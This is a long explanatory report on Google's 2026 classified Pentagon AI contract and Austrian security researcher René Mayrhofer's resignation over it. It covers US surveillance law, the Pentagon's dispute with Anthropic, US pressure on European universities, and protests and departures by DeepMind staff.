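4. **Searching for it.** An analyst can search the stored messages for the professor's name if the search is reasonably likely to find foreign intelligence information. Section 702's querying procedures set this test, and no judge has to approve the search.
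5. **Analysing it with AI.** The analyst asks Gemini to translate the email from German, summarise it and list everyone the professor has discussed the system with. The contract allows this as a "lawful government purpose". Its sentence on mass surveillance doesn't apply, because the professor is not in the United States. Neither Section 702 nor Executive Order 14086 requires separate permission to use a language model.
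6. **Complaining.** Under Executive Order 14086, the professor can complain through Austria's data protection authority without proving that any surveillance took place. An official at ODNI investigates, and the review court can examine the result. The final answer will say that the review either found no violation or ordered a remedy, without saying which. The professor will not learn whether anyone read the email, let alone whether Gemini did.

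As an email provider, Google hands over a user's messages because US law compels it to, and it had to do so long before it signed the Pentagon deal. As an AI supplier, it gives the government a tool for examining material the government already holds, whatever the source. Google chose this second role, and Mayrhofer's note is about it. Even if he moved all his email to an Austrian provider, Gemini could still summarise a message of his that the NSA had obtained some other way.

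The deal therefore doesn't change what US agencies may collect about Europeans, but it may let them use more of it. Agencies never have enough trained people to translate and read every foreign message they store, so many of those messages probably have little effect on the people who wrote them. A model that reads German as easily as English could go through far more of them. This is an inference from what such models can do, not from any known Pentagon project, but it gives Europeans a sensible reason to worry about the AI contract even though the surveillance laws are old.

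### Has the United States called unlawful acts lawful?

In his own argument about the contract, Mayrhofer complains that the government's idea of what is lawful has been "repeatedly demonstrated" to violate international law, and he links to criticism of three military campaigns as support.

The link to the United Nations concerns American air strikes on boats allegedly smuggling drugs. In October 2025 Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, said the strikes "violate international human rights law" and had reportedly killed more than 60 people, according to UN News' *US strikes in Caribbean and Pacific breach international law* (2025). President Trump called the strikes a necessary escalation, according to Newswav's *US ‘drug boat’ strikes are illegal and need to be investigated*. His administration had told Congress earlier that month that the United States was in an armed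 conflict with drug cartels. If it were, the more permissive laws of war would apply.

The Oxford page is about the January 2026 operation in which US forces bombed targets in Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro. Janina Dill, a professor of global security at Oxford, wrote in *The illegality of the US attack against Venezuela is beyond debate* (Dill, 2026) that four days later it was "barely contested" that the operation had violated international law. OSV News reported that Secretary of State Marco Rubio did contest it, calling the raid a "law enforcement operation" rather than an invasion. Michael Waltz, the US ambassador to the UN, also denied that there was a war or an occupation. IFHV (2026), a publication from a research institute in Bochum, Germany, notes that this is hard to reconcile with Trump's announcement that the United States would "run" Venezuela.

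Mayrhofer's third link leads to an open letter on the legal website Just Security about the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. In the text reprinted by The Wire, the signatories, more than 100 international law experts based in the United States, expressed concern about "serious violations of international law". According to Stanford Law School's *Over 100 International Law Experts Warn* (2026), they believe the strikes violated the UN Charter and may be war crimes.

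Other scholars have raised two objections to the experts' case on Iran, though neither is a general defence of the war's legality. One group disputed the letter's conclusion that an American strike on a primary school was a potential war crime, according to the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *International law experts discuss possible violations of international law* (2026). Two law professors, Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen, suggested that the attack and the mild reaction of some Western governments reflected a wider dissatisfaction with the ban on using force. CISAC's *Aggression, Plain and Simple* (2026) replies that experts agree the war was clearly illegal.

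"Demonstrated" is still a little too strong. A UN official, an Oxford professor and a large group of experts are good authorities, but none of them is a court, and the US government rejects the criticism of the boat and Venezuela operations. It would be accurate to say that most specialists who have spoken up consider these operations illegal. That is enough for Mayrhofer's argument about the contract, which lets the government initially decide what is lawful. heise online notes that AI reportedly also supported the capture of Maduro, so the disputed operations are not far from the kind of work the Pentagon wants AI for.

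The three examples are about killing and the use of force, though, not surveillance. International law on spying is less settled. The main human rights treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, forbids arbitrary interference with privacy, but the United States has long maintained that the treaty doesn't bind it outside its own territory. The UN committee that monitors the treaty disagrees. Mayrhofer's argument would have been more direct without international law. Ordinary US law already lets American officials collect and search Europeans' messages, so they would not need a bold legal theory to put those messages through Gemini.

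### Does the deal reach the NSA?

The NSA is part of the Department of Defense, so an agreement with the department could cover it without mentioning it. The department has also listed intelligence among the purposes of its classified AI agreements. But Transformer, Axios and heise online all describe the customer only as the Pentagon or the Defense Department, and don't say which of its agencies may use Gemini. It is therefore possible, perhaps likely, that the NSA has access to Google's models, but this is not proven.

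None of these accounts describes an American agency using Gemini on the messages of people in Europe. But any such request would be secret, as would any change Google made to its filters for it. ODNI's yearly count would not reveal such use either, because it covers only the number of people targeted, not the software analysts use on their messages.

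## What is Google's case for the deal?

Google argues that democracies need good AI to defend themselves and that companies able to build it should help. The company's case comes from an April statement, a memo to staff, and the reasons its executives gave in 2025 for dropping their old limits on military work. The Pentagon adds that elected governments, not their suppliers, should decide how the military lawfully uses AI. Google did not respond when Business Insider asked about Mayrhofer's resignation, so the article repeated the April statement.

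### The April statement and Kent Walker's memo

Google spokesperson Jenn Crider said the company was "proud to be part of a broad consortium" of companies providing AI and infrastructure for national security, according to eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* (2026). She added that Google remained committed to a "private and public sector consensus" against using AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The word "consensus" implies that the Pentagon already shares these limits, in which case Google would have little need to enforce them.

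Kent Walker, president of global affairs at Google's parent company Alphabet, made a fuller case in a memo to staff on 28 April, the day after the signing. The Financial Times' *Google told staff it is ‘proud’ of Pentagon AI contract* quotes the memo. Walker wrote that Google had "proudly worked with defence departments" since its earliest days, and that staying engaged with governments would help democracies benefit from responsible technologies. He pointed out that Google had done classified work before, including on cyber security, translation for diplomats and healthcare for veterans. He no doubt picked agreeable examples, but they show that classified work isn't always targeting or spying.

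Walker also noted that all governments can already get open-source AI, run it on their own systems, and may use it for national security. On this view, refusing the deal would not keep AI out of the Pentagon. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a refusal would have protected Europeans from AI-assisted surveillance, but it probably understates the contract's importance. If open-source models were just as useful, the Pentagon would have had little reason to negotiate for Gemini.

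His claim that Google's approach was "in line with" that of other major AI labs is only partly right. OpenAI and xAI had accepted similar language about lawful use, but Axios described Google's contract as reportedly more permissive than OpenAI's. Charlie Bullock, the legal researcher who criticised the deal's "should not" wording, told Nolan that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee that the Pentagon would not use its models for certain kinds of domestic mass surveillance. Google's contract has no such guarantee. Bullock cautioned that OpenAI had published only a small part of its contract and that other passages might undermine the guarantee.

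Walker had also put a short note in a staff newsletter on the day of the signing. It expressed strong support for "the consensus that has emerged in the field regarding lawful use of AI" but did not mention a deal, Transformer reported.

### Why Google changed its principles in 2025

Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, another senior Google executive, wrote the February 2025 post about the new principles. They argued in Google's *Responsible AI* that since 2018, AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology, and governments and standards bodies had published common rules for it. They also described a global competition for leadership in AI. "We believe democracies should lead in AI development," they wrote, guided by freedom, equality and respect for human rights. They said companies and governments that share those values should work together on AI that protects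 people and supports national security.

Google would weigh benefits against risks and stay consistent with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". It would also consider whether a customer wanted a custom product or a general-purpose one that was already widely available.

Hassabis made the case more urgently that month in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025). "Western democratic values are under threat," he said, and Google was "duty bound" to help where it was uniquely able to. His examples were defences against cyberattacks and biological attacks carried out with AI. He still opposed lethal autonomous weapons, though he acknowledged that some countries were building them.

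When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it promised not to use the unit's technology for military purposes, but by 2025 it was selling that technology to armed forces. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, an April 2025 interview, Perrigo (2025) asked Hassabis whether he had compromised. "Nothing's changed about our principles," Hassabis replied. He said the fundamental principle had always been that benefits must substantially outweigh the risk of harm. He added that the world had become much more dangerous and that nobody could take it for granted that democratic values would win.

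Alex Turner, the researcher who left DeepMind over the deal, quotes this interview in *Why I left Google DeepMind* and writes that Hassabis "told us nothing had changed". Hassabis made the remark in public a year before Google signed the Pentagon contract, so it was not a promise to staff about that contract. Turner objects that a principle is something people commit to in advance so that they can't talk themselves out of it later. His argument is the stronger one. Hassabis did not invent the test of benefits against risks, which was already in the 2018 principles, but those principles also named weapons and forms of surveillance that Google would not work on whatever the benefits, and the 2025 version does not.

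Hassabis reassured staff more directly at an internal meeting in January 2026, saying he was comfortable with Google's position and saw good reason to help elected governments with work such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, TechSpot reported. Those are defensive fields, and even Mayrhofer, a pacifist, makes some allowance for strictly defensive work. But the contract Google signed three months later covers any lawful purpose.

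### A European argument for supplying the Pentagon

Hassabis is British and works in London, so at least one prominent European has defended this kind of work. He told Perrigo that Google's help with cyber defence and biosecurity was "very important for the West", which includes Europe. He led DeepMind when Google signed the deal and moved to a new role in August 2026, leaving colleagues in charge of Gemini, as he explained in Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*.

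He did not say what Europeans would gain from a better-equipped Pentagon, but most EU countries belong to NATO and depend on American intelligence and military technology. If Gemini helped an analyst notice preparations for an attack on Poland, Poles would benefit, and the analyst might well have found the evidence in foreigners' messages. A European who wants that protection has a reason to accept some American surveillance abroad.

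The argument has less force for Mayrhofer. Austria is neutral and outside NATO, though it still benefits from its neighbours' security, and the government he fears is the one that would provide the protection. The argument also doesn't justify every term of the deal. Turner argues that even if Ukraine would fall unless the United States adopted autonomous weapons, Google could still supply the Pentagon under a contract that ruled out particular uses.

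### The Pentagon's argument about who decides

When Anthropic demanded limits on how the military used Claude, the government replied that the start-up had no right to dictate national policy, the Financial Times reported. There is a serious democratic argument for the government's position. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but nobody elects the executives of an AI company. If they could veto lawful operations, they would have a say in defence policy without being accountable to voters.

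Pentagon officials also worry that a supplier might withdraw. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor" in its classified systems, according to Defense One's *Pentagon will ‘never again’ rely on a single AI provider, official says* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported in March that Michael wanted all the AI companies on "the same exact terms" because he needed redundancy. He later called the May agreements a "counterstatement" to the dispute with Anthropic.

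The democratic argument is weaker when lawmakers haven't written the rules. Axios reported in the week of the signing that Congress was far from passing any limits on military AI, which leaves officials to apply laws that mostly predate the technology. The argument is weaker still for Europeans like Mayrhofer, who can't vote for a different US government if they object to how the Pentagon uses Gemini and can only ask their own governments to complain.

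Much of the Pentagon's work with Gemini is mundane, which is part of the case for supplying it. Cameron Stanley, the department's AI chief, told CNBC that AI was saving "thousands of man hours" every week, eWeek reported. Staff can use Gemini on the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform for tasks such as writing documents and doing research, according to Lawfare. In March the department began introducing Gemini agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, to automate routine jobs.

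Those examples come largely from unclassified networks. Google had signed the classified agreement only the day before Stanley's remarks were reported, so he is very unlikely to have been counting hours saved under it. Michael had said that the agents would start on unclassified systems because most users were there, "and then we'll get to classified and top secret", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Google to Provide Pentagon With AI Agents for Unclassified Work* (2026). Clerks will probably outnumber intelligence analysts among Gemini's users on classified networks too. But Mayrhofer's warning is about the analysts, and the clerks' paperwork is not evidence of what the analysts will do with Gemini.

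### What refusal cost Anthropic

Google also had a commercial reason to sign. Anthropic had held a $200 million Pentagon contract since July 2025, the same value as the one Google amended in April. Anthropic lost that contract when it refused the "lawful use" terms. The Pentagon also told the military and all defence contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months and labelled the company a "supply chain risk", Nolan reported. According to Turner, the government normally reserves that label for compromised foreign firms. He adds that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth at first claimed that contractors had to give up Claude even for work unrelated to the military, but later backed down.

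The Pentagon used two separate legal designations, so Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results:

- **San Francisco.** By the time Google signed, a federal judge had called the label "Orwellian" and blocked its enforcement, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. In August a federal judge in the city found one of the designations unlawful.
- **Washington.** On 25 September the federal appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had sufficient grounds to consider Claude's continued use in its systems a national-security risk covered by law, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Neomi Rao agreed and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

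Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026) and exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November. Morse thought a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

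The September ruling can't have influenced a contract that Google signed in April, but the label itself could have. Nolan writes that Google can point to the legal and business risks of refusing. But Google's public statements expressed pride and didn't mention pressure, so this is mostly an argument others make on its behalf. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who left Google in 2023, speculated that fear of being treated badly by the Trump administration had led the company to change its principles in 2025. He stressed that he had no inside information.

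Turner warned colleagues before the deal that Google was exposed because it had many government contracts and was fighting monopoly cases. But Google had some room to object. Microsoft filed a court brief supporting Anthropic, which Google as a company did not do, and the Pentagon still included Microsoft in its May agreements.

Google's decision would be easier to understand if it signed out of fear, because the government punishes companies that refuse. But that motive fits badly with the rest of Google's case, in which Hassabis and Manyika described governments and companies cooperating because they share values. It would also be a reason to take Mayrhofer's distrust of the government more seriously.

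### The drone contest Google left

Google still turns down some military work. On 11 February 2026 it told the government that it was dropping out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop technology for voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones, although its proposal had been among those selected. Google's official reason was a lack of "resourcing", but the decision followed an internal ethics review, according to records seen by Bloomberg and described in an article that Turner quotes.

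Both explanations could be true, and nobody has published the review's conclusions. Turner, who has little reason to flatter Google, sees the episode as a sign that its ethics review can stop at least some projects. The Next Web suggests that Google distinguishes between selling access to general-purpose AI and building specific weapons. That matches the distinction in the 2025 post and makes the two decisions look consistent.

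It also shows why the review is unlikely to help Europeans. The contest had a stated purpose, so Google's reviewers could judge it before any engineer began work. An analyst who uses Gemini on a classified network to summarise a European's emails doesn't first submit a proposal for Google to review.

### How much of this answers Mayrhofer?

Mayrhofer wrote that "any lawful purpose" will include mass surveillance of EU citizens. Crider and Walker both limited their assurances to domestic mass surveillance, so neither denied it. Pentagon officials insist on every use that US law permits, which supports his reading of the contract. Google's supporters can fairly reply that the United States watched foreigners long before Gemini existed and could do so with another company's AI. That is a reason to doubt that Google's refusal would have made a difference, but it isn't evidence against Mayrhofer's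 prediction.

The case is stronger against his prediction that Google's AI will likely be used directly against him and his family. The Pentagon has deliberately spread its work across several suppliers, so an analyst who did take an interest in him might use a different model. That lowers the chance that Gemini would be used, but not the chance that someone would read his messages. It also doesn't answer his reason for resigning, because he left to avoid being part of the Pentagon's work and never suggested that his departure would stop it.

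Google's executives do not address Mayrhofer's claim that the US government has become hostile to him as a European academic. Hassabis and Manyika wanted to work with governments that share a commitment to freedom and human rights. Their case depends on the current US government being one of them, which Mayrhofer doubts.

Google could have asked for terms that covered people like Mayrhofer. Before the deal, Turner drafted model contract language under which AI analysis of any individual, "regardless of nationality", would have to be proportionate and could not begin solely because of the person's political expression. He accepts that the Pentagon would have refused these terms, but argues that Google could then have turned down the deal.

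## Has the US government become hostile to European academics, and how have they responded?

Since early 2025 the US government has ended grants to European research projects and sent foreign partners questionnaires about their politics. In August 2026 the US ambassador to Belgium threatened a European university by name. Most of this pressure fell on institutions and particular fields of research. Publicly known cases of action against individual European academics are much rarer, and the US government disputes the best-known one.

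Mayrhofer wrote that the US government had become hostile to him as a European academic. Business Insider paraphrased him as saying that it had become hostile to educational institutions, which is easier to support than what he wrote.

### What Ghent University told its staff

As evidence, Mayrhofer cited a Politico report about a message Ghent University had sent its staff about a year earlier. Belga covered the message shortly after the Trump administration moved in April 2025 to freeze $2.3 billion in federal funding for Harvard. Ghent's rector at the time, Rik Van de Walle, had publicly backed Harvard the week before.

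Besides advising staff on travel and on questions from US authorities, Ghent University told them to store sensitive data only on its own servers and to put any new partnership with a US institution through its human rights assessment. It explained that climate change, gender and diversity were increasingly subject to censorship in the United States, and that research on them often went unfunded or was suppressed.

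According to both Belga and The Brussels Times, Ghent's stated reason for its advice about servers was the risk that American decisions could lead to censorship or data loss. The advice therefore isn't evidence that Ghent shared Mayrhofer's fear of surveillance.

Ghent's human rights assessment applies to all the university's international partners, not just American ones. Eva Brems, a Ghent law professor who helped design it, gives its history in *Universities as human rights actors* (Brems, 2026). In 2015 a university advisory body was discussing an agreement with an Israeli institution while many Ghent academics were calling for a boycott of Israel. Its members did not want to single out one country, so they asked Brems to propose a way of screening all international partners. Since 2017 Ghent has refused to work with any partner that has a record of serious human rights violations. Its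 agreements also let either side leave if the other becomes involved in such violations.

In 2025, Ghent was applying a test it had devised for everyone to American universities. It felt the need to remind staff of this, which suggests they had not been treating American partners as a risk. Neither Belgian report mentions any instruction to end existing work with the United States, so The Brussels Times exaggerated when its headline described Ghent as warning "against collaborating".

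### Questionnaires and lost grants

In early March 2025, two researchers at Wageningen University in the Netherlands received a politically charged questionnaire from the US Geological Survey (USGS), their partner on a project that uses satellites to monitor forests, according to Cursor's *TU/e concerned about academic freedom in the US*. The USGS sent it on behalf of the US government, which was reviewing whether its spending abroad matched President Trump's priorities. Foreign recipients of American money had to say, for example, whether their project had any diversity elements and whether their organisation worked with communist or socialist parties. One of the researchers said some of the questions "really give you goosebumps".

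Wageningen alerted other Dutch universities. On 19 March, Leiden University told its researchers not to answer such forms from the USGS or other American funders, although it did not yet know whether any of them had received one. In its notice, *Researchers advised not to respond to US questionnaire* (Leiden University, 2025), the university said there were 36 questions and called them a violation of academic freedom.

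Asking a forest researcher about the political contacts of a whole university goes well beyond a government's right to ask what its grants pay for, and it makes European academics answer for American domestic quarrels. But the form went to people because they had American funding, so it is not evidence that the government had taken an interest in them personally.

By late May 2025, four projects at the University of Copenhagen had also lost US funding, according to University Post's *University of Copenhagen rector condemns Trump’s Harvard crackdown*. A week before the article appeared, the administration tried to strip Harvard of the right to admit international students, which would have forced those already enrolled to leave the country or lose their residence permits. The administration accused Harvard of tolerating antisemitism and working with the Chinese Communist Party. A federal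 judge blocked the measure within a day.

The effects in Europe were uneven. Eindhoven University of Technology told Cursor in March 2025 that it had seen no direct effects on its researchers, though it expected some eventually. Mayrhofer hasn't said that he lost a grant or received a questionnaire.

Later proposed rules for US federal research grants could affect every field. They would give political appointees the final say instead of expert reviewers, and would require applications to fit the president's policy priorities, Moran reported in *Europe voices concerns on changes to US federal grant rules*. In July 2026 European scientists joined many thousands of others in objecting to the rules, which they feared would harm international collaboration as well as academic freedom.

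None of these measures singles out Europeans. American universities and researchers bore most of the cuts, and Europeans suffered as their partners or as recipients of the same funds. The administration can fairly be called hostile to certain subjects and certain universities, but it is harder to justify calling it hostile to European academics as a group.

### Visas and border checks

In the best-known case of action against an individual, US border officers turned away a French space scientist who was travelling to a conference near Houston in March 2025. France's research minister, Philippe Baptiste, said officers had searched the scientist's phone and found messages critical of the administration's research policy. The US Department of Homeland Security denied any political motive and said he had been carrying confidential information from Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear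 weapons laboratory. If Baptiste was right, the case is close to what Mayrhofer fears, because officers would have used a European academic's private messages against him. Neither government has published enough evidence to establish which account is correct.

The case worried universities all the same. The rector of the University of Copenhagen, David Dreyer Lassen, advised staff to go ahead with trips to the US but consider taking a computer with no sensitive material on it, according to University Post's *Heading to the US?*. The University of Twente in the Netherlands also warned staff about checks at the US border.

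Jan Danckaert, rector of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB), said in autumn 2025 that he no longer expected to qualify for a US visa because he had criticised the state of academic freedom in the United States. Without waiting for a refusal, he withdrew from an October trade mission to the country led by Princess Astrid of Belgium, as The Brussels Times reported in *VUB chancellor pulls out of US trade mission citing visa worries* (2025). Ghent's new rector, Petra De Sutter, also stayed away.

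Danckaert's decision shows that fear of the US government was affecting what senior European academics did. It doesn't show that the government would have kept him out, since he was only predicting a refusal. Mayrhofer's sentence about Google's AI has the same weakness. Both men drew conclusions about their own situations from the general political climate, though they may be right.

### The ambassador's threat to Ghent

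Three months after Mayrhofer wrote his note, the US government threatened Ghent, the university he had cited, for suspending an American philosopher. Nathan Cofnas, who was on a one-year research post and describes himself as a "race realist", had publicly accused Jason Arday, a Cambridge professor, of plagiarism. Arday contested the accusations, resigned in early August 2026 and was found dead on 14 August. Ghent suspended Cofnas on 20 August and said it was looking into his public statements.

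The next day the US ambassador to Belgium, Bill White, wrote that Washington was "reviewing any relationships we have with Ghent University" (UnHerd, 2026). He noted that the United States regularly funds research and exchanges at foreign universities. He said Ghent was retaliating against an American scholar for accurate reports of academic fraud (AFP, in Noovo Info's *Affaire Jason Arday*, 2026).

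White backed down within a week. On 27 August he announced that Ghent and Cofnas had agreed to lift the suspension, and said he looked forward to working with De Sutter. Cofnas credited him with helping to get the suspension lifted. But it had to end soon anyway, because Ghent's rules limit preventive suspensions to seven working days. The day before White's announcement, the university had already replaced it with other measures, including remote work and a ban on teaching. White's threat did not end the investigation, and in late November Ghent extended these measures until the end of February 2027, as The Brussels Times reported in *Ghent University extends disciplinary measures against philosopher* (2026).

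European academics disagreed about who was endangering academic freedom. Attenborough (2026), who writes for a British campaign group critical of Ghent, reports in *Cofnas to remain at Ghent after intervention by US ambassador* that more than 900 academics signed an open letter saying the proceedings appeared to be at least partly retaliation. In a rival letter, Ghent academics said the university had ample grounds under its own code of conduct. De Sutter said she supported academic freedom "100%" and that her critics did not know the file. Tijl De Bie, a Ghent professor, opposed the suspension but called the ambassador's intervention "clearly blackmail by a foreign state" (translation quoted in *Nathan Cofnas’s punishment by Ghent University is walked back*, Why Evolution Is True, 2026).

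This is the clearest example of an American official using research money to threaten a named European university. It supports the view that the administration will pressure European institutions. It is weak evidence for Mayrhofer's claim about individuals, because the person at the centre of the case was an American whom the ambassador was defending. There are no reports that Ghent lost funding.

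### Cooperation continues

Many European universities still want to work with the United States. Friederike Schröder, managing director of German U15, an association of large German research universities, told QS Insights that the change was "less a sudden rupture" and more of a "climate shift". She saw more caution and hedging, but said institutional and scholarly ties "remain deep".

Times Higher Education's *‘Academic diplomacy’ can bridge political divides, says EUA head* (2026) reports that in May 2026, the month of Mayrhofer's note, Josep Garrell argued that universities should be able to keep cooperating when their governments fall out. Garrell, president of the European University Association, which represents 900 institutions, also said that rectors were increasingly worried about geopolitical tensions. His position differs from that of Mayrhofer, who gave up a working relationship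 because of what a government might do with his employer's products. However, Garrell was speaking about links between universities, while Mayrhofer's decision concerned Google, a company with a Pentagon contract.

Universities meanwhile tried to depend less on American goodwill. More than 100 European institutions and academic organisations signed a March 2025 statement by ALLEA, the federation of European academies, against threats to academic freedom in the United States and elsewhere. The signatories noted that funding cuts also hurt researchers outside the country who work with Americans, according to the University of Groningen's *UG endorses European statement on American threats to academic freedom*. In April 2025 Dutch institutes began listing research data on US servers that might need to be moved, as DutchNews reported in *Dutch institutes assess risks to academic data stored in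 US* (2025).

Giving up American technology is harder. Twente advised staff to keep sensitive data off US servers and cloud services, even though its staff were storing files in Microsoft's cloud. U-Today's *UT alerts employees about collaborations with the United States* noted the contradiction and added that the US government can request such data. The advice touches on Mayrhofer's concern about American access to Europeans' information, though it predates the Google deal by about a year.

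In late 2026 the European Commission also published a draft European Research Area Act, which would protect the freedom of research if adopted. Peter Maassen and Jan Palmowski welcomed it but warned that it has a long way to go before it becomes law (Maassen and Palmowski, 2026, *The EU’s ERA Act will protect research freedom*). Such a law could restrain European governments and universities, but it could not stop an American agency from cancelling a grant or reading an email.

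### Would university rules stop work with Google?

No European university, academy or academic association appears to have replied publicly to Mayrhofer's note, including his own university in Linz. There also seems to have been no organised academic response to Google's Pentagon deal, though Google's employees protested. The statements about Harvard, grants and academic freedom mostly came earlier and were about other issues.

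Perhaps the closest parallel to Mayrhofer's warning is an open letter in which eighteen full professors and one associate professor urged Dutch universities to stop using American cloud services. They wanted to protect privacy-sensitive data about students and staff, according to Ad Valvas' *Protect your students and employees against Big Tech, scientists warn*. They share Mayrhofer's interest in privacy, but their letter is not about military work.

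Universities have rules on defence research, though most were not written with a company like Google in mind. Some German universities have a "civil clause", a commitment to do research only for civilian purposes. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (2025) defends these clauses by recalling that the Technical University of Berlin had helped build Hitler's war machine. At the university's opening in 1949, a British general said that the Allies had vowed never to let such a machine rise again. Political opinion has been moving against such restrictions. In its 2024 report, an expert commission that advises the German government on research proposed ending the separation between civilian and military research, and in March 2025 the European Commission presented a rearmament plan.

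A civil clause would probably not stop a German university from working with Google on phone encryption. The clause covers the purpose of the university's own research, and encrypting phones is a civilian purpose. Sales to the Pentagon by another part of Google would not change that purpose.

Belgian universities rely more on case-by-case review. The University of Antwerp allows defence-related research but requires researchers to report it, and warns that well-intentioned work can still be misused. Researchers at Hasselt University must check whether a project involves direct collaboration with military partners, according to the university's *Ethics Committee on Human Rights and Research Security*. That check alone would not identify a project with Google, which supplies the US military but is not part of it.

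The human rights assessment that Ghent pioneered comes closest to covering Mayrhofer's objection. The five Flemish universities agreed on a common model in 2019, which Brems and Vandenhole (2026) describe in *Human rights screening*. The model covers private companies as well as universities. Reviewers judge the partner separately from the project, so a harmless topic does not excuse a partner's involvement in serious or systematic human rights violations. At Ghent, almost all refusals have been due to the partner's record.

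If Ghent wanted to sign a research agreement with Google, staff would first screen the company and pass any concerns to the university's human rights contact point. The reviewers would then have to decide whether supplying Gemini to the Pentagon involves Google in human rights violations, which would be difficult because they could not find out how the Pentagon uses the model on classified networks. Even if they found a risk, they could recommend going ahead, with monitoring, if the project was likely to do more good than harm. No university is known to have reviewed Google in this way because of the deal. By May 2026, the Flemish human rights commissions other than Ghent's had dealt only with Israeli partners.

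The assessment covers only formal agreements that commit the university. This leaves out much of the cooperation between academics and company engineers, such as joint papers, conference visits, guest lectures and the supervision of doctoral students. A Flemish professor who shares Mayrhofer's objections would have to decide alone whether to stop cooperating in these ways, much as he did.

But this kind of screening is spreading. Brems counted three French-speaking Belgian universities, ten Dutch, two Irish and one Swiss that had adopted such policies in the previous two years, mostly in response to the war in Gaza. Her list, which she said was not exhaustive, includes no Austrian university.

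### The contact that researchers lost

Mayrhofer's resignation has affected research in one concrete way, because academics can no longer reach Google through him. When he moved back to Austria after nearly two years in California, he wanted to make it easier for other outsiders to reach the Android team than it had once been for him. In posts preserved in *rene_mobile's Twitter Archive*, he wrote that he was taking "practically relevant, open research questions back to academia" and would help bring results into practical use. He invited anyone interested in Android security research to contact him.

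The contact helped both the academics and the company. Academics often don't know which problems a company's engineers are stuck on, and they can spend years on a solution that would never work on a cheap phone. Mayrhofer could tell them what mattered before they began. If they later had a better way of, say, storing a digital identity card on a phone, he could find the engineers responsible and explain why it deserved their time, which is much harder to ignore than a paper sent to a general address.

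He can still do the academic half of this. In his departure announcement on Elektrine, he lists network privacy and the transparency of software supply chains among the subjects he will keep studying. Because much of Android's code is public, he and his students can examine it without Google's permission, report flaws and publish improvements. But his students can no longer ask him to raise a matter inside the company, or learn from him what the team plans to do next.

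Mayrhofer's departure matters less if others at Google also have academic contacts, as some of his former colleagues presumably do. No research group has said publicly that a project suffered because he left. The loss is probably greatest for younger researchers and small universities, who have fewer other ways to reach a large American company.

Mayrhofer told Business Insider that the decision to leave was hard only because he had to weigh the good he could still do in Android security against tolerating the military work. He did not depend on the salary, and he called himself "quite privileged" as a tenured academic in the EU. He said he did not blame colleagues who stayed, since many of them are not in that position.

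## Which Google engineers in Europe spoke out or resigned?

Besides Mayrhofer, the best-known objectors are Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori of Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. Both publicly criticised the Pentagon deal in April 2026, about three weeks before Mayrhofer sent his note to colleagues. They resigned in October, four months after the press reported the note. Other DeepMind staff also left, but nobody has published a total.

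### Two critics in April

Kirsch, a research scientist, wrote on X on 28 April, the day Google confirmed the deal, that he was "incredibly ashamed", a phrase IBTimes UK used in its headline. He stayed in his job for another five months.

Liguori, an Italian research engineer who lives in London, told Bloomberg in April that Google had responded to workers' concerns by encouraging them to trust its leaders. "But it's all left very broad," she said (also quoted in IBTimes UK). She worked on using AI to route power through the electrical grid more efficiently, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026), and her job had nothing to do with the military.

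Liguori's objections to Google began with its work for Israel. Under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract from 2021, Google and Amazon provide cloud services to the Israeli state. In an interview for *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026), Liguori said she knew nothing about Nimbus when she joined DeepMind in May 2023. She became increasingly aware of it during her maternity leave, while watching the war in Gaza on her screen.

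Google and its critics disagree about what Nimbus does for the Israeli military. Google says the work is "not directed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads" connected with weapons or intelligence. But training materials leaked in 2022 showed that Israel's defence ministry could get Google's tools for face detection and object tracking. The materials don't prove that the ministry used them, but Breese cites reports that it used such tools to identify Palestinians. The contract forbids both companies to deny their services to particular government bodies. Google had therefore accepted limits on its control over a customer five years before it signed the Pentagon deal.

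Liguori returned to work in August 2025 and soon wrote to her team, asking how they could do "AI for good" and not even talk about Nimbus. A senior manager rejected her request to discuss the contract at a team meeting. She then shared news articles about it in internal channels, and says Google deleted those containing the word "genocide" under a policy against aggressive language.

She had therefore been protesting for about eight months when Google signed with the Pentagon. She signed the April letter to Pichai. The day after Google announced the deal, probably 29 April, she stopped working, using up sick leave and holiday. Mayrhofer's note is dated nearly three weeks later, so it can't have influenced her decision.

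### Turner's departure in June

Alex Turner, who worked for DeepMind in California, tried to change the contract before Google signed it. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, he describes his 25-page proposal, which included contract language and ways to oversee the Pentagon's use of the models. He says experts in military and surveillance law praised it. He sent it to Demis Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. Relatively junior employees did a first review, and the senior staff never got back to him. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, he writes that senior managers had meanwhile insisted that Google would not sign.

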